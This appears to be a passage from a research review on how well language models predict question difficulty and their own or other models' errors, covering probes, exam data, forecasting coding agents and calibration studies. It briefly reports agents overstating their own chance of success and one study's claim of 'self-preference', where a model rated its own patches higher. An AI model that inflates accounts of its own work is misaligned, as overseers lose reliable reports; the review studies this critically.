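Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for other models. But they measured the two on different questions. For difficulty for people, they used contest problems that range from fairly easy to extremely hard. For difficulty for models, they used GSM8K, which contains only grade-school word problems, and a narrow range of difficulty lowers the expected correlation. A cleaner test would measure both kinds of difficulty on the same questions.

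The probes' 0.88 also isn't directly comparable with the 0.44 for GPT-4.1's ratings. The probes learned from hundreds of questions with known difficulty, whereas the models that gave ratings had none, and the questions came from different exams. A probe may also use clues to difficulty, such as a problem's topic or length, that don't require any deeper understanding of what people find hard.

Lugoloobi and Russell also followed a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards correct answers. Probes for human difficulty stayed about as accurate or improved, while probes for model difficulty lost up to half their accuracy in some layers. When the researchers pushed the original model's activations in the "easy" direction, it solved more problems and its answers rambled less, so the direction affects the model's behaviour. Both results come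 from one small model, and the study did not test whether the probes could predict which questions a model would get wrong.

### Whether questions that are hard for people are hard for models

In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models failed more often on questions people found harder, but that even large models made some errors at every level of difficulty, including the easiest.

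Li and colleagues treated their 21 models as a class of students. They fitted a Rasch model to the models' answers to estimate how difficult each question was for the models, then compared this with its difficulty for students. They also counted the questions on which the two difficulties differed most.

| Exam | Rank correlation of the two difficulties | Hardest third for students: solved by over 90% of models | Easiest third for students: most models failed |
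|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

On these exams, knowing that a question was easy for people was much more useful for predicting how models would do than knowing it was hard. Hardly any question that students found easy was too hard for most models. But many of the questions that students found hardest were easy for nearly all of the models, so a warning that most people would fail a question is of little use in predicting whether a strong model would.

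The medical results need some caution because Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, answered a surprisingly high 71% of the medical questions correctly. It answered only 23% of the SAT maths questions correctly. Something other than medical knowledge, such as clues in the answer options, may have raised its medical score.

Li and colleagues also tested whether each model's difficulty ratings predicted its own errors. The AUROC averaged 0.56, barely above chance. They call this a lack of introspection, but the models had rated the difficulty of exam questions, not their own chance of success. They did not collect self-reported confidence, so their results cannot show whether it predicts errors better than difficulty ratings do.

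A weak result was to be expected. If ratings are related to a model's errors only through difficulty for students, their correlation with those errors is roughly the product of two others: the match between ratings and student difficulty, and the match between student difficulty and difficulty for models. For GPT-4.1, averaging over the four exams, that is

0.44 × 0.28 = 0.12

GPT-4.1 got about 10% of the questions wrong. With that error rate and normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.12 implies an AUROC of about 0.57, which is what GPT-4.1 achieved.

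GPT-5 doesn't fit this pattern. Its ratings matched the students' results less well than GPT-4.1's did. The same calculation gives it an AUROC of 0.56, but its actual AUROC was 0.67, the highest of all 21 models. The 0.67 is imprecise because GPT-5 made only 30 to 40 errors on each of three of the exams. Still, its ratings seem to have reflected both the students' trouble with the questions and its own, which the curse of knowledge could cause.

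A less encouraging explanation is that the models saw the official answer while rating each question. If GPT-5 would have chosen a different answer, seeing the official one may have made the question look harder or more confusing. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's answer usually doesn't have the official answer to show the model.

### Questions that almost everyone can answer

Exams are meant to separate good students from weak ones, so they contain few questions that almost everyone gets right. Some other tests consist entirely of questions that ordinary people should find manageable. One of them, SimpleBench, has over 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many with a trick. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The test's makers used to state on its website that these people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but have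 now crossed that statement out. With only nine people tested, a gap of two points was always weak evidence that people do better than the model.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that people find simple. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, with each family built from one original.

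The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and on average they got all four tries in a family right 85.8% of the time. Most of that drop is expected, because four independent tries with a 97% chance each would all succeed only 89% of the time. The five models succeeded at least once in every family.

These models were therefore likely to answer a question correctly if it was easy for people. Knowing that a question was easy did not help identify the 2% to 4% of answers that were wrong, because an accurate estimate would be close to 100% for every prompt in the exam.

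The type of task was more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbols. These rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose the original prompts partly by how surprising it would be for a leading model to fail them.

A fairer method would choose questions by testing them on people, regardless of how models do. *HumanSightBench* (2026) does this for vision. Each of its 2,876 questions had to pass checks that people could solve it, that it had one clear answer and that nobody could guess the answer from the text alone.

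Errors that cluster in images also affect how difficulty for people converts to a model's own chance of success. A model's advantage over people is probably smaller on images than on text, so an offset fitted to written exams would overestimate the model's chance of, for example, correctly counting the mugs in a photograph.

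## How well models predict the success of other models and agents

Many exam questions that students find hard are easy for nearly every model, so other models' results may predict a strong model's failures better than people's results do. Language models learn from much the same text by similar methods, so if several get a question wrong, another may well get it wrong too. One way to use this similarity is to run other models on the question and count the right answers. Asking one model to predict how the others would do takes less compute, but this helps only if that model can identify the questions the others would get wrong.

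High accuracy in predicting a model's success can be misleading. If a model solves 95% of questions, a forecaster who always predicts success is right 95% of the time and misses every failure. A fairer baseline is a forecaster who knows how strong each model is but nothing about the individual questions.

### Betting on six models' answers

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) had three models, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, forecast whether six others would solve each of 100 maths and logic questions, such as whether 67,273,901 is prime. The forecasters saw each question and a short description of each of the six models, but no names or answers. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and after each of the first three rounds the forecasters learned which models had been right.

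The forecasters predicted success or failure in both versions of the experiment, and in one version they also placed bets. For the bets, they started with 1,000,000 fictional coins, staked between 1 and 100,000 on each forecast, and won or lost the stake at even odds. Each forecaster completed each version three times, producing 5,400 forecasts per version.

The forecasts were right 79.1% of the time without bets and 81.5% with them. If bets made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 9% of the time (p = 0.089). The six models' actual results cast doubt on Todasco's further conclusion that language models are "pretty good at knowing what other LLMs know".

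| Model | Questions it solved | Predicted to solve, without bets | Predicted to solve, with bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 97% | 90% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| DeepSeek R2 | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 38% | 48% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22% | 48% | 29% |

Someone who always predicted success for the first four models and failure for the last two would have been right 86.2% of the time, more often than the forecasters in either version. The comparison is slightly unfair because the forecasters did not know these scores at the start, but one round of results was enough to show which two models were weak.

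The table also makes it possible to estimate how much the forecasters knew about individual questions. Suppose they had predicted success just as often for each model but had picked the questions at random. For Gemma without bets, they would then have been right about

0.48 × 0.22 + 0.52 × 0.78 = 51%

of the time. Averaged over all six models, random picks would have scored 76.4% without bets and 80.8% with them. The real forecasts did better by 2.7 points and 0.7 points. The forecasters therefore knew a little about which questions a given model would fail, and betting seems to have helped mainly by making their forecasts more uniform.

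In one betting run, Mistral predicted that Gemma and Claude 3 Haiku would fail every question and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both DeepSeek models would solve every question. For Gemini, it predicted success on exactly 75 questions, or three rounds' worth. The predictions in this run were right 82.3% of the time, slightly more often than in the average betting run.

With betting, accuracy rose from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last, while without betting it rose only from 79.4% to 82.3%. Forecasters could have made the larger gain just by noticing which models were weak, since the descriptions gave them little information about this. DeepSeek R1 turned out to be the best of the six models, but its description gave it about 67 billion parameters and presented it as a balance of "performance and resource efficiency". In one run without bets, Mistral predicted that R1 would solve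 only 37% of the questions.

The size of the bets was more informative than the forecasts alone. Forecasts were right 74% of the time with stakes of up to 1,000 coins, 76% with stakes of 1,001 to 10,000, 89% with stakes between 10,000 and 40,000, and 99% (168 of 170) with stakes of 40,000 or more. Ranking forecasts by these four groups gives an AUROC of about 0.62 for telling right forecasts from wrong ones.

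Two things besides knowledge of the questions could produce this pattern. Bets on the four strong models were safer than bets on the weak ones, and a forecaster who bet only on the strong ones would have won 94% of the time. Bets also grew as the forecasters got richer. In the first round, they had 1,000,000 coins for 150 bets, so their bets could average at most 6,667 coins. Before the last round, they had 4.3 million coins on average and knew which models were weak. The largest bets won more than 94% of the time, so they may reflect some sense of which questions were easy, but they made up only 3% of the total.

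These forecasters had no special training for the task. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) instead trains models on records of whether a named model answered correctly.

### Forecasting whether a coding agent will succeed

Some coding tasks are consistently harder for agents than others, so a good forecaster should be able to predict many failures. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) examined repeated attempts to fix the same software problems. In each of its four collections of attempts, at least 71% of the variation in success was between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. Difficulty also largely carried over when the same model worked in a different framework (the program that gives the model tools and instructions). Across 7,102 tasks, success rates in two frameworks had a rank correlation of 0.67, even though the model solved 47% of the tasks in one and 33% in the other.

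*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) found that fixed properties of a task can predict whether agents solve it. However, some of those properties describe the correct solution, which a forecaster would not normally have.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models forecast such results. Three coding agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks usually require changing several files of a real program. For each agent, a second agent running the same model then assessed the chance of success. This second agent could read the program's files but not run or change them.

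The assessor made forecasts at several stages. Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing program. During the work, it saw what the coding agent had done so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, known as a patch. In another version of this final review, it had to look for faults before giving a probability. The table shows the average forecast at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

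| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Halfway through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for faults | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

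Nearly all the forecasts were far too high. Always forecasting the agent's true success rate would have given a Brier score between 0.17 and 0.23, depending on the agent (lower is better). The best score from any assessor was 0.26.

The ranking was also weak. Under standard assumptions, even the best AUROC for predictions made before the work began, Claude's 0.64, corresponds to explaining only about 5% of the variation in success. *Continue or Restart?* used different tasks and agents, but its figure of 71% suggests that far more of the variation could have been predicted.

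All three assessors ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, though they had less information. With only 100 tasks, chance could explain each difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the assessor more confident and distracts it from the difficulty of the task. On one task involving a browser's dark mode, an assessor gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the name of the required setting would be hard to find. After seeing a patch that looked sensible, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

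As the agent worked, the GPT and Claude assessors usually became less confident that it would succeed, but their confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below the true success rate. The average came close to the true rate in between, but Claude did not get better at identifying which runs would fail.

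Looking for faults lowered every assessor's forecasts, which brought them closer to the true rates but did not always improve the ranking. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on tasks where the agent had succeeded and by 12 where it had failed, so a fitted curve could have made the same correction. Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary reviews reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when GPT looked for faults. Claude and Gemini seemed to find real problems, since Claude's forecasts fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, although these differences could be due to chance.

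In one case, an agent wrote a patch that added a field to a list in a library catalogue's software, but the patch failed. An ordinary review had put its chance of success at 85%. The assessor looking for faults found that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the results, and put the chance at 25%.

The three assessor models often agreed on forecasts that were wrong. Before the work began, they all agreed on whether success was likely for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. When they looked for faults, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. Shared errors can make it less useful to ask a model about other models, because it may overlook the same difficulties they do.

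### Whose success the assessor is forecasting

Kaddour and colleagues want the assessor to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model will succeed. In the prompt excerpts in their paper, they ask it to estimate the probability of success, evaluate "agent progress" or review "the proposed patch", without telling it which model does the work. Its reply is therefore closer to an estimate about others than to self-reported confidence, even though the assessor and the coding agent are the same model.

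In a small further test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini each estimated the chance that their own and the other's patches would succeed. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Kaddour and colleagues describe GPT's result as self-preference, but both models rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT's agent succeeded more often on the full set of 100 tasks. The assessors may instead have noticed which model did better work. They were still poor at telling which of a model's patches would succeed, with AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.57, so their knowledge may have resembled that of Todasco's forecasters.

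Agents that explicitly forecast their own success are also overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for their chance of solving a command-line task before they acted. On one set of tasks, the estimates were 13 points too high for GLM-5.2 and 38 points too high for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, the models lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

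Estimates made during a task can be just as bad. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks stated 77% confidence on average, but only 31% of them succeeded. Their confidence became a useful predictor of failure only near the end. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that several models became more overconfident as they worked.

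None of these studies tests the same model with both questions on the same tasks, so their results can't show whether an agent ranks tasks better when it forecasts its own success or another agent's. They do show that asking about an unnamed agent isn't enough to remove overconfidence.

### How a hundred repeat analyses would turn out

A forecaster can also treat a piece of work as one of many repeated attempts. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to do this for data analyses. First, GPT-5.2-Codex analysed 11 data sets, each with a yes/no question, such as whether referees give more red cards to football players with darker skin. It answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

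Rewolinski and colleagues ran each analysis 100 times with small changes that should not have affected the conclusion. In some runs they renamed the data columns, and in others the user said which answer to expect. They did the same with shuffled data, which contained no real relationships. A single run could produce a "yes" on any of the 11 data sets, but the full set of runs supported a firm "yes" on only five.

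A supervising agent then read the code and conclusion of an analysis. It had to imagine repeating the analysis 100 times with "slightly different reasonable decisions" and say how many repeats would give a more positive answer. Rewolinski and colleagues compared this number with the share of actual repeats that did. The rank correlation was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data.

Most of the supervisor's replies were between 30 and 70, which Rewolinski and colleagues criticise as hedging. Some hedging was correct, though. If there are few ties, the true shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. With a correlation of 0.34, Kahneman and Tversky's correction would give estimates a standard deviation of

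0.34 × 29 = 10 points

which puts nearly all of them between 30 and 70. On the shuffled data, the estimates should have stayed even closer to 50. The supervisor's main problem was that it had little idea which analyses were unusual.

The question itself may have lowered the correlation. It was about different decisions in the analysis, but the real repeats differed in column names and in hints from the user, which were not part of the question. It also covered stability, not correctness. A supervisor could correctly predict that all 100 repeats will agree even if they all reach the same wrong conclusion.

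### Forecasting scores on whole benchmarks

Models do better when they forecast average scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from 1,519 papers. They had models predict each score from a description of the benchmark and how the researchers ran it, which left out the benchmark's name and all results. The table gives the average error in points on a 0 to 100 scale.

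| Forecaster | Results from 2023–2024 | Results from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The average score, every time | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Average of benchmarks with similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5's errors were about a third smaller than those from always guessing the average. This is much better than on the Brazilian exam, where none of the ten models' difficulty ratings beat guessing the average. One likely reason is that benchmarks differ from each other more than questions on one exam do, and their descriptions reveal features that affect the score, such as whether questions have two answer options or twenty.

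To check that GPT-5 was not remembering published results, Park and colleagues also had it forecast 79 results from papers that had just appeared. Its average error was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average score. Access to a search engine lowered its error to 14.1. In a small trial on older results, seven doctoral students in the field had an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average score.

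GPT-5 also put related tests in the right order much more often than chance. These tests were different parts of one benchmark, run with the same model, prompt and scoring. Qwen3-32B ordered them correctly nearly 20 percentage points less often, although its average error was only about 5 points larger.

Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors in forecasts of accuracy. In 32 of them, GPT-5 underestimated how mistakes build up over a series of steps. In 34 others, it relied too much on the score that random guessing would earn, and in 22 it assumed that a model's general ability would carry over to the task.

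Park and colleagues also asked GPT-5 how confident it was in each forecast. Among the new papers, the 23 forecasts with more than 50% confidence had an average error of 9.3 points, compared with 14.1 for the whole set. So GPT-5's confidence gave some indication of which forecasts would be more accurate. GPT-5 also forecast the study's main result, predicting that its own average error would be 16.0 points. The actual error was 14.7.

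Forecasts become far more accurate when the forecaster sees how other models did. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They asked GPT-5.5 to predict a model's missing score after showing it the results of the five models whose known scores followed the pattern most similar to that model's. Half of its predictions were within 3.5 points of the actual score.

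Much of that accuracy depended on knowing the names of the models and benchmarks. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid the names, the median error rose to 4.70 points, close to the 4.63 of a statistical method that also didn't use them. With the names, GPT-5.5 could use what it had learned about particular models and perhaps recall the missing scores themselves. That knowledge wouldn't help it predict the scores of a new model that nobody has written about.

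The statistical method works much like the Rasch model with deviations, but it applies to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Two underlying factors explain over 90% of the variation between models on benchmarks they share, and the larger factor is general ability.

This regularity holds for averages, but much of it disappears for single questions. A benchmark score combines hundreds of answers, so a model's unexpected successes and failures largely cancel out. A forecaster could predict the nearly equal totals of Luo and colleagues' two models almost perfectly and still not know which answers to check.

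### Keeping track of who knows what

Asking about others might also work better because models can represent another's knowledge more easily than their own. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested this with a text game about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe. The model plays one of several characters. They see objects go into containers but miss whatever happens while they are out of the room. At the end, one character must name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns their team a point.

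Before that, the model can tell another character something, ask for information, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point. If its teammate left before someone swapped the contents of the box, the model should tell the teammate. If the model's own character left while others stayed, it should ask, since they could have swapped the contents. In the remaining cases, where the character who must answer already knows the contents, passing is best.

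Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. The people tracked their own knowledge and their teammate's about equally well, but the models didn't do equally well at both when they had to act without first writing out any reasoning. The table shows how a group of the more capable models did under that restriction. Giving the same reply every time would score 50% on the first row.

| Task | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge |
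|---|---|---|
| Choose an action in the game | 53.2% | 89.3% |
| Say whether the character knows the contents | 61.5% | 95.0% |
| Choose an action, given a list of what each character knows | 91.9% | 98.1% |

Five of the seven models in the first row scored exactly 50% on their own knowledge. In the last row, most of them acted correctly when given a list of who knew what, which shows that they understood the rules. They had trouble working out from the story that their own character might have missed something.

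Reasoning removed much of the problem. In one case, GPT-5's character saw an apple go into a box and then left the room. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed instead of asking its teammate. With reasoning, it noted that the three players still in the room could have moved the apple, and asked. The best reasoning models were nearly perfect on every task.

The comparison between self and other is not quite even. When the teammate's information is out of date, the story describes the swap that the teammate missed. It doesn't describe any swap that the model's own character may have missed, because the character didn't see one, so the model has to consider an event that may never have happened. A fairer test would include a teammate who leaves the room at the same time as the model's character, so that the story leaves out whatever both of them missed.

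The knowledge in this game also comes entirely from the story. How well a model tracks what its character and teammate know, for example by noticing that its character left the room, might not predict how well it judges whether it knows the capital of Australia or how many people know it. Agents can also misjudge real teammates. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), they rarely declined help from a specialist model that was weaker than they were.

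## Whether self-reported confidence holds more than shared difficulty

A model asked how sure it is of an answer may only be judging how hard the question looks. Its reply would then contain the same information as a guess about how other models would do, so asking about others would lose nothing. But the reply may also contain information specific to that model, such as a signal that it lacks a particular fact. Asking about others would leave that out.

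Researchers test this by checking whether a second model can predict a model's errors as well as its own confidence reports do. If so, those reports probably contain little information that only the first model has. The comparison needs care, because a stronger second model can also do better by knowing more about the subject.

### One scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting asked 20 models for yes/no judgements about questions from six benchmarks, using 421 to 1,000 questions from each. One benchmark was SQuAD, a reading test whose answers appear in paragraphs from Wikipedia. They removed the paragraphs, which turned it into a test of general knowledge, and asked each model whether it could answer without them.

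An ordinary correlation between two models' yes-or-no replies can understate how much they agree about difficulty. Suppose two models rank the questions in the same order of difficulty, but one says yes to the easiest 90% and the other only to the easiest 20%. Their replies have a correlation of just 0.17. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which is 1 in this example. It assumes that each model places questions on a hidden, continuous scale of difficulty and says yes to those on the easy side of its threshold.

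Moran and Whiting then looked for common factors, which are scales of difficulty that many models share. On SQuAD, one factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in the hidden judgements, far more than the next factor. The models mostly sorted the questions along one scale and differed in where they switched from yes to no. The main factor was weaker on the general-knowledge and legal benchmarks. The method's assumptions failed on mathematics and programming, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

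A common factor in the models' self-reports does not prove that they lack self-knowledge. Their results on SQuAD had an even stronger common factor, at about 68%, because many questions were hard for all of them. Even models with perfect self-knowledge would therefore give similar self-reports. A better test is whether the differences between two models' self-reports match the differences between their results.

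### Whether the more confident model does better

If models know their own abilities, then when one says it can answer a question and another says it can't, the first should be right more often. Moran and Whiting tested this for every pair of models by correlating the difference in confidence with the difference in correctness. The correlation, measured by Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on OmniMath's olympiad problems and 0.072 on MathBench's competition mathematics problems.

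Even these small correlations came mainly from pairs with unequal accuracy. Among pairs with similar accuracy, the correlation vanished on every benchmark except MathBench. Unequal accuracy can produce a correlation without any private self-knowledge. If one model in a pair fails every question and always predicts that it will, any difference between the two models depends only on the other one's confidence and results. The correlation can then be positive just because the other model can tell easy questions from hard ones.

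Moran and Whiting also simulated models whose knowledge of their own chances was entirely separate. They shuffled the questions independently for each model, keeping its confidence and result on each question together. Differences in confidence predicted differences in results much better in this simulation than in the real data, again except on MathBench. So the real models could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but almost all of that ability came from judgements they shared.

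On MathBench, the signal came from pairs in which only one model was trained to reason. The median tau was 0.129 for those pairs and not significant for the others. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried it first and then reported whether they had succeeded. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, since the model found out by trying. Such a report is still useful to someone who only wants to know whether to trust the answer.

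Because the test records a single yes or no, two models that both say yes count as equally confident even if one is much surer. The test could therefore miss a weak private signal.

### A weak link on contested questions

The shared judgements were not very accurate either. Moran and Whiting scored each question on how confident the models generally were and on how well they generally did, and correlated the two scores. They repeated this for contested questions, on which 10% to 90% of the models said yes and 10% to 90% were right.

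| Benchmark | All questions | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (facts) | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| OmniMath (olympiad mathematics) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MathBench (competition mathematics) | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench (legal tasks) | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Much of the agreement between confidence and performance thus came from questions that nearly every model answered correctly or nearly every model failed. Some of the drop in correlation is automatic, because leaving out these extremes narrows both scales. Halving the spread of one scale would by itself lower a correlation of 0.59 to about 0.34. Still, users most need help with contested questions, where the models' shared sense of difficulty explained at most about 5% of the variation in their shared performance.

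The one clear exception came when Moran and Whiting asked models that had solved a problem with extra information whether they could have solved it without that information. On MathBench, these judgements had a correlation of 0.36 on all questions and 0.34 on contested ones.

### Pooled self-reports against a model's own

Next, Moran and Whiting picked a typical model for each benchmark, and two for SQuAD, and asked each model 20 times about its confidence on each question. The share of yes replies gave a finer measure of that confidence. They compared this share with the average of all the models' single yes/no judgements, and with a simple classifier. The classifier used features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as the reasoning's length and how often it contained words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". The table gives the AUROC of each method for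 predicting which questions the typical model answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Model | Its own 20 judgements | Average of all models' judgements | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| OmniMath | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
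| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |

The average of all the models' judgements beat the model's own judgement in six of the seven rows and nearly tied with it in the other. Its mean AUROC across the rows was 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the model's own.

But each model in that average judged only whether it could answer the question itself, not how other models would do. The result therefore supports asking many models about themselves, and supports asking one model about the others only if it can guess what the rest would say about themselves.

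Repeating the question to Claude 3 Haiku removes random variation between its replies, but if Haiku consistently underestimates a question's difficulty, all 20 replies will share the mistake. Pooling across different models cancels many such mistakes. If Haiku could state the pooled figure exactly, its AUROC would rise from 0.622 to 0.750, but its actual guess about others would contain errors of its own. The models' weak results at predicting each other's answers and code suggest that these errors could be large.

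The classifier did better than the model's own judgements in four of the seven rows, so the reasoning often contained clues that were missing from the final yes-or-no answer. But the classifier had an advantage, because Moran and Whiting fitted it to questions with known results, while the models had no such feedback.

### Predicting one's own errors and another model's

Training can remove this disadvantage. For *Generalized Correctness Models*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B on about 10,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Each learned to predict both its own correctness and the other's. In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in another it also saw the answer. They then tested the predictors on about 3,500 other questions, with these AUROCs:

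| Predictor and target | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama predicts Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When both models could see Llama's answer, Qwen was much better than Llama at spotting Llama's errors. Qwen answers more questions correctly (83.5% on MMLU, against Llama's 78.3%), so it could check Llama's work. Any advantage Llama had from self-knowledge was too small to make up for this.

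The two predictors were closer when they saw only the question. A fair comparison is between the average of the two self-predictions and the average of the two predictions about the other model. Each average includes each model once as predictor and once as target, so neither benefits from a stronger predictor or an easier target. With questions alone, the averages were 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for predicting the other model. When the predictors also saw the answers, the averages were 0.813 and 0.830.

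An advantage of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. In two pairs of smaller models, again given only the question, self-prediction has an advantage of 0.005 and 0.009. All three gaps favor self-prediction, as would be expected from a very weak private signal, but none is large enough to matter in practice.

Training might have covered up self-knowledge that the models had before. The researchers therefore had five untrained models, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, predict each other's correctness as well as their own. AUROC averaged 0.685 for self-prediction and 0.694 for predictions about the others. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for each of the five models. It predicted Mistral 7B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 for Mistral's predictions about itself.

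Training on other models' results also helped. Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.835 when it trained only on its own results and 0.867 when it trained on those of eight models, including itself, though part of the gain may come from having eight times as many examples. When the predictor saw the chosen option but not the explanation, hiding the models' names lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of what it learned applied to all eight models.

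### What remains when models disagree

If two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, information about one is nearly as good as information about the other, so a private signal could exist and still make no visible difference. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. On average, two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since two models that were each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, would agree on 52% of questions.

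Ashuach and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly, instead of asking the models for their confidence. The probes used the models' activations after they had read the question. For each target model, the researchers compared a probe on its own activations with probes on the other models' activations. If only the target's activations contain a signal about its success, the probe on those activations should predict more accurately.

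Across all the questions, the target's own probe had no consistent advantage. Gemma's activations were usually the best outside source for predicting the other models. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, the target's own probe won in all nine combinations of three models and three factual question sets, but it had no advantage in mathematics.

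A model may recall one obscure name and not another because of accidents of its training, and its activations can reflect whether the recall worked. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself, which is the same for every model. The results across the network's layers fit this explanation. For facts, the advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through, and then grew.

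However, the signal was very weak. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen3-32B as an outside source, the advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, two of the factual sets, was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC for the three smaller models. The reported figures imply that the target's own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 there, averaged over layers, so even with direct access to the model's activations they could hardly predict which questions it would get right.

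The choice of questions also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Normally, if Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma knows the answer, Llama is more likely to know it too. On questions where exactly one of them is right, the same evidence makes Llama less likely to be right. The test is therefore good at showing that a private signal exists, but it exaggerates how much the signal would help on ordinary questions. Users also can't identify these questions in advance without knowing which answers are correct.

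A private signal in the activations doesn't have to appear in what a model says about its confidence, either.

### Choosing whether to answer

A model might act on private knowledge that it doesn't report. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests this with the Delegate Game, which borrows from experiments that let animals skip a trial when they are unsure. The model first sees which of 50 questions a teammate answered correctly. It then answers each later question or passes it to the teammate, trying to get as many right as possible for the team.

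Ackerman first tested each model on the same questions without a teammate. A model that can detect its own weaknesses should delegate the questions it got wrong in that test, but it could also pick out those questions because they look hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly two things are related after removing what other variables can explain. These variables included the question's topic, its length and, for the science questions, how hard people had rated it.

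As another control for models that return token probabilities, Ackerman asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would get each question right, with seven ranges from "<5%" to ">80%". Few other studies of self-knowledge have asked models to estimate how a named group of other people would do.

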